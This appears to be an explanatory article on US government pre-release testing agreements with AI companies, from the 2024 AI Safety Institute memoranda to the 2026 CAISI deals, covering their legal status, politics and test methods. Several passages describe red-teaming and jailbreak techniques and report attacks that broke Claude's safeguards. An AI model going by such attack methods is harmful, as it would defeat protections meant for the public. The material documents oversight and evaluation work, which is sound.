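# US government pre-release testing agreements with AI companies, from the 2024 AI Safety Institute memoranda to the renegotiated 2026 CAISI deals

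## The 2024 agreements and the institute that signed them

AI companies have signed voluntary agreements that let a small US government office test their new models before the public can use them. The first two were memoranda of understanding (MOUs), which are written statements of how two parties intend to cooperate. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each signed one with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. The institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In May 2026, CAISI announced that it had renegotiated both memoranda and signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

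Neither the government nor the companies appear to have published the text of any of these agreements. Public knowledge of them comes from official announcements, what the companies choose to report, press stories with unnamed sources, and inference. For the 2024 agreements, nearly all of it comes from the official announcement, which is a few hundred words long.

### Why test a model before release

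The agreements concern frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Developers train these models on large amounts of text and other data rather than programming each ability, so they have to run experiments to find out what a model can do. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, said in a 2024 interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank, that some developers "continue to be surprised" by new models (*The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*). Pre-deployment evaluation means running such experiments before the public can use the model.

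Christina Knight, a former senior adviser at the institute, explained the main testing methods in a podcast, Frazier, Knight and Patja's *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (2025). Some evaluations measure capability by setting the model problems in areas such as coding or mathematics and scoring its answers. Others measure how well the model resists an attacker. In red-teaming, experts or other AI models play the attacker. They first probe widely for weak spots, for instance by telling the model that it lives in a fictional world without safety rules, or by spreading a harmful request over a long conversation. They then target the weak spots they found, so that the developer can repair them. Tests become less reliable once their answers leak into training data, because a model can then get everything right on the old test and still do badly on a new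 one with very similar questions.

The timing of testing matters because a developer has more options before release than after. Before release, it can retrain the model, add a filter, restrict who gets access or delay the release. It can still do some of this afterwards, but people who meant harm may already have used the model, and if the company has let the public download it, nobody can recall the copies.

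Companies run such tests themselves and have good commercial reasons to. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Kelly for CSIS, raised this and asked why the government needed its own testers. Kelly answered that protecting national security and public safety is a core job of government, and that federal agencies have unusual expertise in cyberattacks and biological threats. She added that each laboratory was developing its own standards, but the field needed a common one. Another reason, according to Knight, is that many independent researchers cannot get the computing power needed for thorough tests.

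The argument about expertise is the strongest. A company can hire good hackers and biologists, but it cannot easily hire people who know what is in the classified files on foreign weapons programs. A government can mostly address diverging standards by publishing guidance, which doesn't require access to an unreleased model.

NIST was given the job although it has no power to regulate AI. Kelly said the institute was not a regulator because frontier models were so new and changed so fast that it had to be nimble. NIST also had a precedent for voluntary testing. Since 2017, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), it has tested facial-recognition algorithms that developers choose to submit, and has ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sex, age and race. It is an imperfect precedent, because a developer with a good product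 wants to appear in a ranking that helps buyers choose, but gains no such advantage from a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

Another, simpler reason is probably that NIST is not a regulator. A company that shows an unfinished product to a regulator may be handing over evidence for a case against itself, but NIST could not bring such a case. The same lack of regulatory power means NIST cannot require companies to show it anything.

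### From company promises to a federal institute

On July 21, 2023, President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They committed to "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", according to the fact sheet reprinted in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The longer text in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023) lists the subjects to be tested, including weapons development, cyberattacks, a model's capacity to copy itself, and bias. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies intended them to last until regulation on the same matters came into force. External testing meant testing by independent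 experts. The companies promised to share information with governments, but they did not promise to let government testers work on the models.

On October 30, 2023, Biden added a compulsory element with Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). This element applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defines as broadly trained models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Examples include models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that enable powerful cyberattacks, or that evade human control by deception.

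Biden told the Commerce Secretary to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defense, to make developers of such models report to the government. The reports had to cover their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their own red-team tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Biden separately gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming.

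By the autumn of 2023 the companies had promised to test their models and were legally required to report the results, but government staff still had no way to test an unreleased model themselves. The US AI Safety Institute came to fill that gap, although, as Knight pointed out, the executive order does not mention it directly. The Commerce Department announced the institute on November 1, two days after the order, in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was in Britain for the first international summit on AI safety. The institute was to develop standards, provide test environments for researchers and evaluate the most advanced models, in cooperation with a sister institute that the British government was setting up.

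In February 2024, Raimondo chose Kelly, then a White House economic adviser, as director (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). Kelly's head of safety was Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. Kelly's June slide presentation, *U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024), set out a plan that began with "a new government capability to directly test frontier models", focusing first on threats to national security. Congress had not established the institute by statute, and in March 2025 Brookings still described it as existing on a temporary basis.

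Kelly told CSIS on July 31, 2024 that the institute had "commitments from all of the leading frontier model developers" to work with it on tests. Four weeks later, NIST announced agreements with only two companies, and the next three did not follow until 2026. Kelly may have been counting the White House promises of 2023. If so, her remark understated the difference between a general promise of external testing and an agreement to give one particular agency access.

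### The announcement of August 29, 2024

The nearest thing to an official text of the deals is a NIST press release, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It states that each company's memorandum "establishes the framework" for the institute "to receive access to major new models" from that company before and after their public release. NIST repeated this sentence in an email bulletin the same day.

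The wording of the press release leaves much open. There are two memoranda, so their terms may differ. A framework for receiving access is less than a promise of access to any particular model. NIST did not define "major", so a company could presumably decide that an update was too small to count. "Prior to" release might mean a day or three months. The press release also does not describe the form of access, such as whether testers would use the model through an ordinary connection or receive a version without its safeguards, the training, filters and monitoring that stop it from helping with harmful requests. And because the trigger is public release, the wording does not clearly cover a model that a company uses only internally.

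Access after release is useful because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards once it is in wide use. Testers with continuing access can check whether an earlier result still holds.

According to the press release, the agreements also "will enable collaborative research" on how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks, and on methods to reduce those risks. This makes the institute a research partner as well as an examiner. Testers who develop their methods with a company's engineers will understand the model better than outsiders could. They will also be less detached, and the press release contains nothing about how the institute would protect its independence.

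NIST then wrote that the institute "plans to provide feedback" to both companies on possible safety improvements to their models, in close collaboration with the UK AI Safety Institute. NIST did not mention publishing this feedback or sharing it with other federal agencies, and "plans" is weaker than the verbs it used for access and research.

The American and British governments had agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* described the purpose as working "interoperably" with the American institute. Before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the UK institute tested it and shared the results with its American counterpart, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. American officials had therefore seen findings from one pre-release test before they had an agreement with Anthropic or OpenAI.

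The last substantive sentence ties the evaluations to Biden's executive order and to the 2023 commitments. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The duty to report test results ended with it, but the memoranda, which rested on the companies' consent, remained in effect.

### What a memorandum of understanding binds anyone to

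An MOU normally records intentions, so if one side doesn't follow through, the other can complain or walk away but has no contract to enforce in court. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the two company memoranda as "non-legally binding agreements" for this reason. NIST's press release does not address whether they were binding. The best official evidence that they were not came two months later, when Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It calls the testing "voluntary" throughout. It gave the institute 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release, but made this "subject to private sector cooperation". Biden would hardly have needed that condition if he believed the two companies had a legal duty to hand over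 models.

The 2024 memoranda's duration, confidentiality requirements and exit terms are unknown. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with the Commerce Department, which also concerns the institute's work, is available to read and gives some idea of how NIST's lawyers drafted such documents that summer. NIST's director signed it on August 22, 2024, a week before the company deals became public. Kelly is its coordinator on the Commerce side.

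The memorandum uses the verb "intend" in most of its working clauses. The two departments intend to cooperate on evaluating AI models, meet regularly and share findings. Under a general provision, the memorandum creates no "legally binding obligations between the Parties". It lasts five years, and either side can leave but should give at least thirty days' notice. It transfers no money, each department bears its own costs, and all work depends on available funds and staff. It settles little about secrecy, and if the departments need to exchange proprietary information, their lawyers will negotiate any separate agreement required to protect it.

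Under one clause, the Commerce Department intends to lead negotiations with AI companies for access to models "for evaluations by DOC and DOE", the Commerce and Energy departments. So when NIST's staff were negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic, they at least aimed to obtain access that the Energy Department and its nuclear weapons laboratories could use too. Whether the companies agreed to that in August 2024 is not public.

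The comparison is weakest on confidentiality. Two departments of one government do not sue each other, so they lose nothing by leaving everything non-binding. A company that lends out its most valuable unreleased product has far more to lose, and its lawyers would normally want firm terms on secrecy, either in the memorandum or in a separate nondisclosure agreement. The 2024 deals may well have combined a non-binding plan for cooperation with binding rules on secrets. Even without such rules, companies had some protection, because the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, forbids federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority.

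The institute did use a real contract elsewhere, which is easy to confuse with the memoranda. In November 2023 NIST invited organizations to join a consortium to support the institute's work. By mid-2024 it had about 280 members, including universities, civil society groups and large AI companies such as OpenAI. Each member had to sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, or CRADA, as NIST announced in the Federal Register (2023). A CRADA is a standard US legal agreement under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities but not money, and the two sides may keep commercially sensitive results confidential for up to five years.

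NIST wrote one contract template for all consortium members, and outsiders can read it. Unlike a statement of intentions, the contract has formal consequences. When NIST relaunched the consortium with broader aims in 2026, it told existing members that they need not reapply but "must sign an amendment" accepting the changes. NIST says members may contribute models as well as expertise and data. But the consortium exists for shared work on guidelines and measurement among hundreds of organizations, many of them competitors, and no company would share an unreleased frontier model with that group. The contract's terms are therefore poor evidence for the terms of the two private memoranda.

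### How people received the deals

Both companies praised the arrangement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, said the institute would "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, hoped it would offer "a framework that the rest of the world can build on", as Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds* reported. By then sixteen companies had made the 2023 White House commitments. FedScoop judged that the memoranda "go deeper" because they let the government review the models themselves. That seems right about the kind of access, though the 2023 commitments were more specific about what the tests should cover.

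The timing of the agreements also drew attention, because California's legislature passed SB 1047 the same week. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, with penalties for breaking them, and OpenAI, Google and Meta had all written to state lawmakers to object. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) covered the deals alongside the bill. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that it was "important that this happens at the national level", which Jackson read as a dig at California. It is reasonable to prefer national rules, since fifty different state regimes would be hard to follow, but a company could also like the national agreements because, unlike the bill, they carried no penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

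NIST's announcement does not cover what would happen if the institute found a model too dangerous to release. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 comes closest to addressing this. If the institute or another agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would send the finding to the developer, along with any "recommendations regarding risk mitigation". A developer can reject a recommendation, and nothing public about the institute's 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that either company had given up that right.

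### Main events, 2023 to December 2026

- **July 21, 2023:** Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- **October 30, 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **November 1, 2023:** The Commerce Department announces the US AI Safety Institute.
- **February 2024:** Elizabeth Kelly becomes director, and the institute's consortium starts work.
- **April 2024:** The American and British governments agree to develop AI safety tests together.
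- **August 29, 2024:** NIST announces the memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- **October 24, 2024:** Biden makes the institute the government's main contact for voluntary testing.
- **November 19, 2024:** The institute publishes its evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- **December 18, 2024:** The institute publishes its evaluation of OpenAI's o1.
- **January 20, 2025:** President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
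- **June 2025:** The institute becomes CAISI.
- **July 2025:** The Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives CAISI new tasks.
- **May 5, 2026:** CAISI announces the renegotiated memoranda and agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- **May 29, 2026:** A Federal Register notice retitles the consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium.
- **June 2, 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which lets developers offer the government up to 30 days' early access, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains.
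- **By October 2026:** CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

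## How the agreements passed to CAISI in 2025

On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), along with other Biden-era orders and memoranda on subjects from border policy to climate, 78 in all. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic outlasted Biden's order, even though NIST had said that its tests would build on the order.

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and any duty that rests only on the order lapses when a president withdraws it. But a memorandum of understanding is an arrangement between an agency and a company. The agency can make one without a presidential order, provided that the work falls within what Congress has authorized the agency to do.

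NIST could cite such authority. Its June 2025 fact sheet, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, lists both "congressional mandates" and presidential orders among the drivers of its AI work. One of those mandates is the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, under which NIST wrote a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). Testing unreleased models goes beyond writing a framework, but voluntary joint research probably needs no more specific permission.

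Trump's own instructions also implied that work done under Biden's order would outlast it. In the January 20 order, he told two White House policy directors to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders and to "rescind, replace, or amend such actions as appropriate". Three days later, his *Executive Order 14179* (2025) set up a separate review for AI. Three of his advisers were to look for actions that conflicted with the goal of American "global AI dominance", and agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind them. There would have been little to review if revocation had already cancelled everything. Both orders also left intact the powers agencies hold by law.

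The memoranda therefore stayed in effect unless someone ended them, and there is no public sign that anyone did. Their text is unpublished, so they could contain a clause tying them to Biden's order. NIST's public wording suggests they don't, since "building on" an order describes a purpose rather than a legal basis.

The memoranda survived the revocation, but they were probably non-binding. Their future depended mostly on whether the institute kept enough staff to run the tests and whether its new superiors wanted the tests done.

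### Departures and feared cuts

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, left on February 5, 2025. She wrote on LinkedIn that the institute's "future is bright", although the administration's plans for it were unclear, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year. The administration left the institute's staff out of the February AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance called for less regulation.

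Two weeks after Kelly's departure, unnamed sources told reporters that NIST was about to dismiss 497 people. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described the institute as "gutted". The planned cuts targeted probationary employees, typically those in their first year, and most of the institute's staff were still on probation because it was so new. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, wrote that the cuts might end the institute. The cuts were part of a government-wide campaign led by Elon Musk, whose company xAI, unlike the other large developers, had not signed up to help the institute.

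A former senior Commerce official told Axios (2025) that being "allergic" to the word safety might do no harm in the short term, but losing sight of the most powerful models would be dangerous later. The memoranda could give the government access to those models, but it would need experienced testers to learn much from that access.

On March 3, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about one-seventh of the number feared, according to sources who spoke to Axios (2025). Of these, 42 worked in the offices that handle federal money for the semiconductor industry. None were technical staff, so the institute's testers should not have been among them. The number of testers who left voluntarily during those weeks is not public.

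The institute also had some support. At his confirmation hearing, Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, had praised NIST's scientists for their understanding of AI and said he wanted "a light-touch model" built on standards that the rest of the world would adopt. Brookings reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, pledged in February to reintroduce a bill establishing the institute in law. But in January 2026 the House Science Committee was still describing a 2024 bill that "would authorize a similar center". Because no statute fixed the institute's name or duties, Lutnick could change both himself.

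### Lutnick's renaming of the institute

On June 3, 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become CAISI. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In the next sentence he promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". A day later, Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory". The complaint was also odd because the institute had never had the power to censor or regulate anyone.

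Lutnick kept most of the existing arrangement in the six duties he listed. CAISI would stay inside NIST and be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, a role that Biden had given the institute in October 2024. It would make "voluntary agreements" with AI developers, evaluate their models, write guidelines, and work with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

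Lutnick's announcement used the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. He also narrowed its subject matter from research "across a range of risk areas", which NIST had promised in 2024, to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He probably chose "demonstrable" to exclude more speculative worries, such as AI escaping human control, although "such as" leaves the list open. The institute's published evaluations in 2024 had also measured how well models could do software and AI development, but Lutnick's examples included nothing similar. He also left out an early task of the institute, setting standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and did not mention access to models before their release, the central promise of the 2024 memoranda.

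Most of the additions concern other countries. CAISI was to compare American AI with that of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign systems, and check those systems for backdoors (hidden ways to control or compromise them). It was also to defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help secure American dominance of international AI standards. This advocacy fits awkwardly with neutral measurement, because an office that promotes American AI abroad has some reason to want American models to do well in its tests.

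Lutnick also named the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control regulator, among the bureaus that CAISI would work with. CAISI now had explicit instructions to work with a regulator, although it still wasn't one itself.

The announcement does not mention the memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. Lutnick renamed the office but kept it within NIST, so neither company had an obvious reason to need a new agreement. His instruction to "establish" voluntary agreements, however, could suggest that none existed yet. By September, OpenAI was describing itself as one of the first companies to sign with CAISI, although its memorandum predated that name by nine months.

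Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) treated the renaming as a further sign that the administration put innovation first, but noted that evaluations would continue. In July, Carvao (2025) argued that the government was moving from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to putting innovation, speed and competitiveness "above all". Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

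Carvao's reading fits CAISI's stated aims. In March 2026, a NIST presentation (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: the "diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy", international support for American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. It did not list testing new American models for danger as a separate area. MacKenzie's reading fits what the testers went on doing. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, people had expected CAISI to turn from AI safety to AI acceleration, but it kept running evaluations.

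### The seventeen tasks in the AI Action Plan

In his January order on AI, Trump had also asked for a national plan within 180 days. The White House released the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, and the full text is in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan criticizes Biden's order for having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", but it also assigns a long list of work to the office that Biden's officials had created. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December 2025, lists "seventeen taskings" for CAISI. That matches the number of recommendations in the plan that name CAISI, if one that is repeated word for word counts twice.

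The plan mostly does not specify what CAISI would need from AI companies for each task, so the right-hand column below is an inference from the kind of work involved.

| Work given to CAISI | Number of tasks | What it needs from American AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate frontier models for national security risks | 1 | Access to the models, preferably before release |
| Help developers protect their AI from hackers and insiders | 1 | Cooperation, and often inside knowledge of their systems |
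| Build and update national security tests | 2 | Released models are enough to begin with, but the newest ones show whether a test is still hard enough |
| Support research on understanding and controlling AI, and help run a hackathon to find flaws | 2 | Some access, though freely downloadable models would do for much of it |
| Study foreign AI projects and models, including Chinese censorship and possible backdoors | 3 | Little beyond public products for comparison |
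| Guidelines, meetings, data-center standards, incident response, information sharing and recruitment | 8 | Advice at most |

Only one of the seventeen clearly depends on the kind of access the memoranda provided, but it is the most important for pre-release testing. Under it, CAISI was to lead evaluations of frontier systems "in partnership with frontier AI developers", with help from other agencies with expertise in cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. This list of weapons is broader than Lutnick's examples.

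The plan also gives a new reason for this work. Because American companies are ahead, the dangers in their models are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". On this view, testing an American model warns the government early about a future Chinese one. An administration that disliked talk of AI safety could still want access for that purpose. The argument supports early testing, but it gives the government less reason to press the company for changes before release, because the danger it is worried about is in foreign models.

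The White House could assign this task to CAISI, but the administration's plan did not require companies to take part. In July 2025 the plan relied on two agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed under Biden, the only publicly announced ones that gave CAISI access to unreleased models.

### Evidence that testing continued

On September 12, 2025, both companies published accounts of their work with CAISI. These accounts are the best evidence that the 2024 arrangements were still operating.

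Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) refers to "our respective agreements" with the American and British institutes. Under these agreements, testers from both countries had examined the filters on models including Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 before release. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.1 in August, so the work spanned the American institute's renaming as CAISI. The American testers were therefore examining an unreleased model in the months after Kelly's departure, when press reports described the institute as close to collapse. Anthropic said the relationship had grown from "initial consultations" into continuing access at various stages of a model's development.

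OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) dates the company's partnership with CAISI to "more than a year" earlier, which takes it back to the 2024 memorandum. OpenAI also gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf and came out in July 2025, after the AI Safety Institute was renamed CAISI. CAISI later attacked the released version and reported two security flaws, which OpenAI fixed.

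These are the companies' own accounts, and both companies had reason to present the partnership as a success. But NIST confirmed the main point on September 25 in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). NIST linked to both posts and credited the work to the AI Action Plan, under which Trump had told CAISI to help protect American developers from security threats. It wrote that CAISI had been giving such help "for the last year". The plan was then two months old, so it cannot have been the original basis for most of that work. More likely, NIST was placing an existing program under the new president's policy, which would also have made the program easier to defend.

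### Whether the agreements were renewed in September 2025

No primary source supports the claim, made in some secondary accounts, that OpenAI and Anthropic renewed their agreements that month. Neither company mentioned a renewal, an extension or a new signature in its September post, and neither did NIST. OpenAI came closest when it wrote that "we recently expanded our partnership" to cover product security. The two sides could have started this new work under the 2024 memorandum, which already provided for joint research.

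The memoranda could still have been renewed without an announcement. If they had run for one year, they would have expired at the end of August 2025, and continued testing would have required an extension around then. But their duration is unknown, and the Energy Department's memorandum from the same summer had a five-year term.

Officials did not confirm new terms until May 2026, when a spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with both companies were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". The Commerce Department said the terms now reflected Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, so the two sides presumably settled them after the plan appeared in July 2025. The department did not say exactly when.

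## What the companies hand over and how it is tested

The company starts the evaluation process, since nobody else knows when a new model is nearly ready. The amount of notice OpenAI and Anthropic must give is not public. The best evidence on timing comes from two pre-release tests that the US AI Safety Institute wrote up in full. It ran both with UK AISI in late 2024, one on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other on OpenAI's o1.

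The US AI Safety Institute and UK AISI (2024) wrote that they had "a limited period of access" to Claude before its release, but did not say how many days. Anthropic released the model on October 22, 54 days after NIST announced the agreements. If the testers received it under the agreement, they had less than eight weeks, and possibly much less, to connect the model to their test software, run the tests, check the results and report to Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI both received initial findings before they released their models. The public got the Claude report four weeks after that model's release and the o1 report 13 days after o1's.

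### Versions with and without safeguards

The company also decides which version of the model to supply. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it had given American and British testers everything from "completely unprotected versions to models with full safeguards". Developers call a version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests "helpful-only".

Testers need a helpful-only version because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. Suppose they put 100 hard questions about a dangerous subject to two models, and each model answers 4 correctly and refuses the other 96. (These numbers are invented.) When the testers put the same questions to helpful-only versions of the models, the first gets 10 right and the second gets 85.

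The first model could do little harm on this subject even if all its safeguards failed. With the second, only the safeguards stop a user from getting 85 correct answers, so the testers should spend their remaining time attacking those safeguards. If an attack on the fully protected version produces 60 correct answers, the attacker can still get most of the correct answers the model is able to give.

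UK AISI's results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show the same gap. UK AISI gave the model a set of harmful multi-step tasks, such as fraud and cybercrime. The model scored 5.8% when asked directly and 70.6% when the testers added a simple attack. On the tasks it agreed to do, it performed about equally well with and without the attack. The low first score therefore reflected the model's unwillingness and was a poor measure of its ability.

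UK AISI could find this out without a helpful-only model because the safeguards were easy to break. The method fails against stronger safeguards, and some attacks also make a model's answers worse, so a low score under attack can understate the model's abilities. As safeguards improve, testers depend more on companies to provide versions without them.

Critics had raised this problem before the 2024 agreements. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred from Anthropic's brief documentation of the June 2024 model that UK AISI had received only shallow access. The post warned that testers with such limited access could miss dangerous abilities that users, with more time and better techniques, would later find.

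By the autumn the American testers had at least some deeper access. They used a helpful-only version of the upgraded Claude to grade answers to harmful requests, because an ordinary model might refuse to read them. It is unclear whether they also ran their ability tests on that version. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) reports that by May 2026 developers "frequently" supplied CAISI with models whose safeguards they had reduced or removed, which presumably means they did not always do so.

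Even testing a helpful-only version doesn't reveal the most a model can do. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the company's test results as a "lower bound", because further training, better prompts or more time could bring out abilities that no tester had seen.

### Running the 2024 tests

The testers first ran a set of practice tasks and read the results by hand to find faults in their own set-up, because a model can fail a task simply when the test software misreads its output. They then adjusted the instructions and tools, ran the full set of tasks and reviewed the results. The US AI Safety Institute and UK AISI (2024) explained in their o1 report that the early version of the model had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so staff adapted the software, ran the full set, fixed more faults and ran it again.

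In many tests the model worked as an agent, able to take actions as well as answer questions. The testers' software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of what it had done so far. The model replied with its next action, such as a command. The software ran it on an isolated virtual computer, added the result to the record and sent everything back. This continued until the model finished or reached a limit.

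The American testers measured hacking ability with Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional competitions. In each challenge, the model must break into a system or crack a code to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Every model had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. The main score was the share of challenges the model solved at least once, which is reasonable because a real attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked and try again.

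UK AISI chose and ran 47 challenges, 32 of them private so that the answers were less likely to be in the models' training data. Its experts rated the difficulty of the challenges. "Technical non-expert" tasks suit someone like a software engineer with little security knowledge, and "apprentice" tasks suit someone with one to three years of security experience.

The testers also measured how well models could develop software and AI, partly because a harmless model might help someone build a harmful one. In the American test, MLAgentBench, a model tries to improve nine small machine-learning systems. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting point, and 100% means matching the best human result, or the highest possible score if there was no human result.

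The table compares each model with the best of the older models that the testers ran alongside it. The older models were the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, plus o1-preview in some tests. The o1 report also compared o1 with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, solved at least once in ten attempts (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
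| Hacking, non-expert level, same measure (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level, same measure (UK) | 36% | 29% | 46% in the summary, 36% in the body | 46% |
| MLAgentBench, average score (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering, average success (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| Machine learning, average success (UK) | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| General reasoning, average success (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

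Most of these differences are too small to mean much, because a gap of ten points between two models could easily come from changes in the test. The upgraded Claude appears in both reports, which gives a rough check on how stable the scores were. On UK AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, it scored 36% in November and 46% in December. On MLAgentBench, it scored 57% in November but at most 49% in December, after the US testers had raised the number of attempts from five to ten and changed the time limits.

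The clearest result was on Cybench, where o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three more in cryptography. But no model in either report solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. Cyber experts from the institute, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency read records of the models' attempts and commented on how realistic the challenges were.

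The scores in the 2024 reports are out of date. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by May 2026 a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had got through both of UK AISI's simulated computer networks, one in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. The 2024 reports are still useful, mainly because they describe the testing method in more detail than anything the American body has since published about an American company's unreleased model.

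### Biology and the limits of multiple choice

The American biology test used five of the eight parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The questions cover DNA and protein sequences, cloning, laboratory protocols, and figures and tables from papers. Human experts had already answered them, so the testers had human scores for comparison.

The upgraded Claude did worse than the experts on cloning, protocols and figures, and about as well as them on tables. On sequences it did slightly better when it could write and run Python programs. In the main test, o1 matched the experts only on tables. When the testers asked it each cloning question 20 times and took its most frequent answer, it matched them on cloning too.

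Multiple-choice questions can overstate a model's ability, because it may reach the right answer only by eliminating the wrong ones. To check this, US testers rewrote some of the sequence questions for o1 so that it had to produce the answer itself. Scores generally fell, but many of the wrong answers were off by only one, such as 380 where the correct length was 379, and a human marker might have been more lenient.

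The larger problem is that the published questions were about ordinary biology. The American testers said they had not measured knowledge of biological weapons or help with clearly dangerous work, and they remained "uncertain" how o1's abilities translated into real risks. They suggested studies in which people try laboratory tasks with and without AI help. Such studies would measure the risk more directly but would be hard to fit into the few weeks before a release. UK AISI also ran biology tests but chose not to publish the results.

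### Attacking Claude's safeguards

For Claude, the two institutes also tested the safeguards. The US institute took harmful requests from a public collection and tried four attacks, mostly known ones with little or no modification. Without an attack, 98% of Claude's answers scored 1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the lowest mark. Under each attack, at least half scored a 4 or a 5.

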